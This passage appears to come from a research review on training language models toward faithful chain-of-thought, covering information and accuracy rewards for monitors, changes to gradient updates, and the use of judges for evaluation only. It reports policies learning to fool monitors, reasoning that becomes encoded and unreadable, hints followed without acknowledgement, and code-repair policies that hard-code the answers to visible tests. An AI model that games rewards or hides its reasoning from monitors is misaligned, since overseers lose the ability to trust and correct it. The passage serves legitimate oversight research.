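| The same, plus information | 12% / 89% | 1% / 94% | 26% / 51% |
| The same, plus monitor accuracy | 5% / 94% | 1% / 94% | 6% / 81% |

Adding either the accuracy reward or the information reward greatly reduced hacking, even though the policy was still being trained to get favourable verdicts. The accuracy reward worked better on Lean and produced more genuine solutions on all three tasks, but it requires a trusted label for every output, which the information reward does not.

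The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret, because it also rises when hacks become rare. With the information reward, a monitor that never reported a hack would have been right about 88% of the time on coding, 99% on mathematics and 74% on Lean. The actual monitor was only slightly more accurate than that on coding, and less accurate on mathematics and Lean. Its accuracy therefore does not show that it could detect the remaining hacks.

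Changing the policy can sometimes restore a judge's accuracy after training has lowered it. Anwar and colleagues further trained a coding policy that had learned to fool the monitor, using the information reward and a penalty for changing the policy's outputs. The monitor stayed the same, but its accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning.

The main risk is that the reasoning could become informative only to the policy, since the estimate uses the policy's own probabilities. To test this, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving equations while making a monitor predict the wrong answer. They ran this five times with the information reward added. In one run, the policy stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, the reasoning skipped steps and included mistakes that the policy ignored when it answered. In the last, the policy developed an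 encoded form of reasoning that got by far the highest information estimate, but it could no longer solve the equations. Calculating the estimate with another model's probabilities might prevent this, but Anwar and colleagues didn't try it. The information reward also tended to lengthen the reasoning, and policies could exploit errors in the estimate if the regularization was too weak.

The accuracy reward is the more useful precedent for a faithfulness judge. A developer could reward the policy when the judge correctly decides whether a hint changed the answer, rather than when the judge approves of the reasoning. This is close to what Hase and Potts did with their simulator, and it is limited in the same way, because the developer has correct labels only for influences they have tested.

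### Changing the update instead of the reward

A developer can also encourage faithful reasoning without rewarding any faithfulness score. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley changed how reinforcement learning updates a model's weights, while leaving the sampling of responses and the rewards alone. They wanted information to pass from the prompt *P* to the reasoning *C* and from there to the answer *A*, with no direct route from prompt to answer. They state three conditions for this:

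- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- Necessity: *A* depends causally on *C*, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency is measured by how uncertain a second model is about the answer after it receives the reasoning. Completeness and necessity are measured using *g*ₜ, the sensitivity of the answer to each word or word fragment. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity, Σ_P *g*ₜ / Σ *g*ₜ, should be low if the reasoning is complete. The reasoning's share, Σ_C *g*ₜ / Σ *g*ₜ, should be high if the reasoning is necessary.

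An alternative measure of necessity blocks the answer's access to the reasoning and calculates how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

D_KL( p(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ p(*A* | *P*) ).

Jia, Benton and Easley tested the measures on two models, using science questions that contained hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as judged by four language models. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the alternative measure of necessity wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher, and the difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that Qwen could often work out the same answer without its reasoning, which would lower its score even if it had used the reasoning. This check can expose a bad measure, but passing it is only weak evidence that a measure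 is good, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

The conditions also allow some unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a policy to write a false chemical argument for D, and the policy then takes its answer from that argument. The reasoning determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing more, and changing the reasoning would change the answer. All three conditions hold, although the reasoning never mentions the professor.

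The researchers tested four changes to the update:

| Change | What happens during the update |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The answer has no direct access to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The answer keeps its access, but training can't directly strengthen that connection |
| Reasoning-only gradient | Only positions in the reasoning contribute to the change in weights |
| Adversarial perturbation | The algorithm distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope with the distortion |

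For the first experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom wrote them in its reasoning. All four changes made the guess appear there more often. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the count included any reasoning that contained the guessed number, and a correct calculation would contain it whenever the guess was right. The researchers got stronger evidence by altering the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and comparing the effects on the answer. Ordinary training made the answer depend increasingly on the prompt, while the first three changes kept it at least about as dependent on the reasoning as on the prompt. The adversarial method helped less consistently.

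In the code-repair experiment, a program earned reward for passing the visible tests. Nearly all programs eventually passed them, but only about 32% passed the hidden ones, because many just listed the expected answers to the visible tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed this shortcut, and the gradient mask did not help. The other three changes made the shortcut much easier to see in the reasoning, and the reasoning-only gradient did so most reliably. None of them stopped the policy from cheating. A 12-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

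The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems. The attention and gradient masks took too much compute at this scale, so the researchers compared only the reasoning-only gradient with ordinary training. The two policies were equally accurate and followed wrong hints about equally often when hints were first introduced in testing. As ordinary training went on, the policy became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With the reasoning-only gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and the hinted value appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of these cases.

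These results are promising because training used no judge, so the policy was not rewarded for exploiting one. A faithfulness judge could therefore help evaluate the trained policy. The sensitivity measures are less independent, because the changes to the update act directly on the connections those measures test. Hint tests and other held-out measures are still necessary, because changing the update can also change how the policy writes, which can lead a judge to make new errors.

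### Keeping the judge for evaluation only

The simplest way to prevent a policy from learning to exploit a judge is to never reward it based on the judge's score. The developer then can't train directly for faithfulness and has to rely on other methods, such as using examples in which a model admits using hints or changing the training update.

Using the judge only for evaluation does not guarantee that it stays valid. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, training on the task reward alone left the monitor wrong about most outputs on mathematics and Lean. They conclude that avoiding pressure on the reasoning may not be enough. A developer therefore has to recheck the judge whenever the policy changes substantially.

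Developers can also optimize for the judge's score without putting it in the reward. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one the judge rates most faithful. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole training runs. Only about half of the winner's lead over the average run will be real if the judge's errors vary as much as the runs' true faithfulness and both are normal and independent, as with single traces.

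Afrin and Shihab derived a bound for choosing between responses. If the judge's errors on runs behave in the same way, the bound suggests how this overstatement grows with the number of runs, *K*. The bound depends on √(log *K*), so going from 20 runs to 400 raises it by only about 41%. Choosing between a few dozen finished models therefore puts much less pressure on the score than reinforcement learning, which can use it to compare thousands of individual outputs.

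The pressure builds up if developers keep using the same judge. They might change the training data after a poor score, keep the change if the next score is higher, and use the result as the starting point for the next model. Even if each decision is reasonable, the training method can adapt to the judge's errors over several generations. The bound still covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the judge's errors still satisfy the bound's assumptions after each change.

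Following the Frontier Model Forum's advice to use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms and data would create this kind of pressure. Developers can still act on the scores, and would have little reason to collect them otherwise, but they should report the chosen model's faithfulness using a measure that played no part in those choices. If they also published how many runs and changes the judge helped select, outsiders could estimate how much of the reported gain came from selection.
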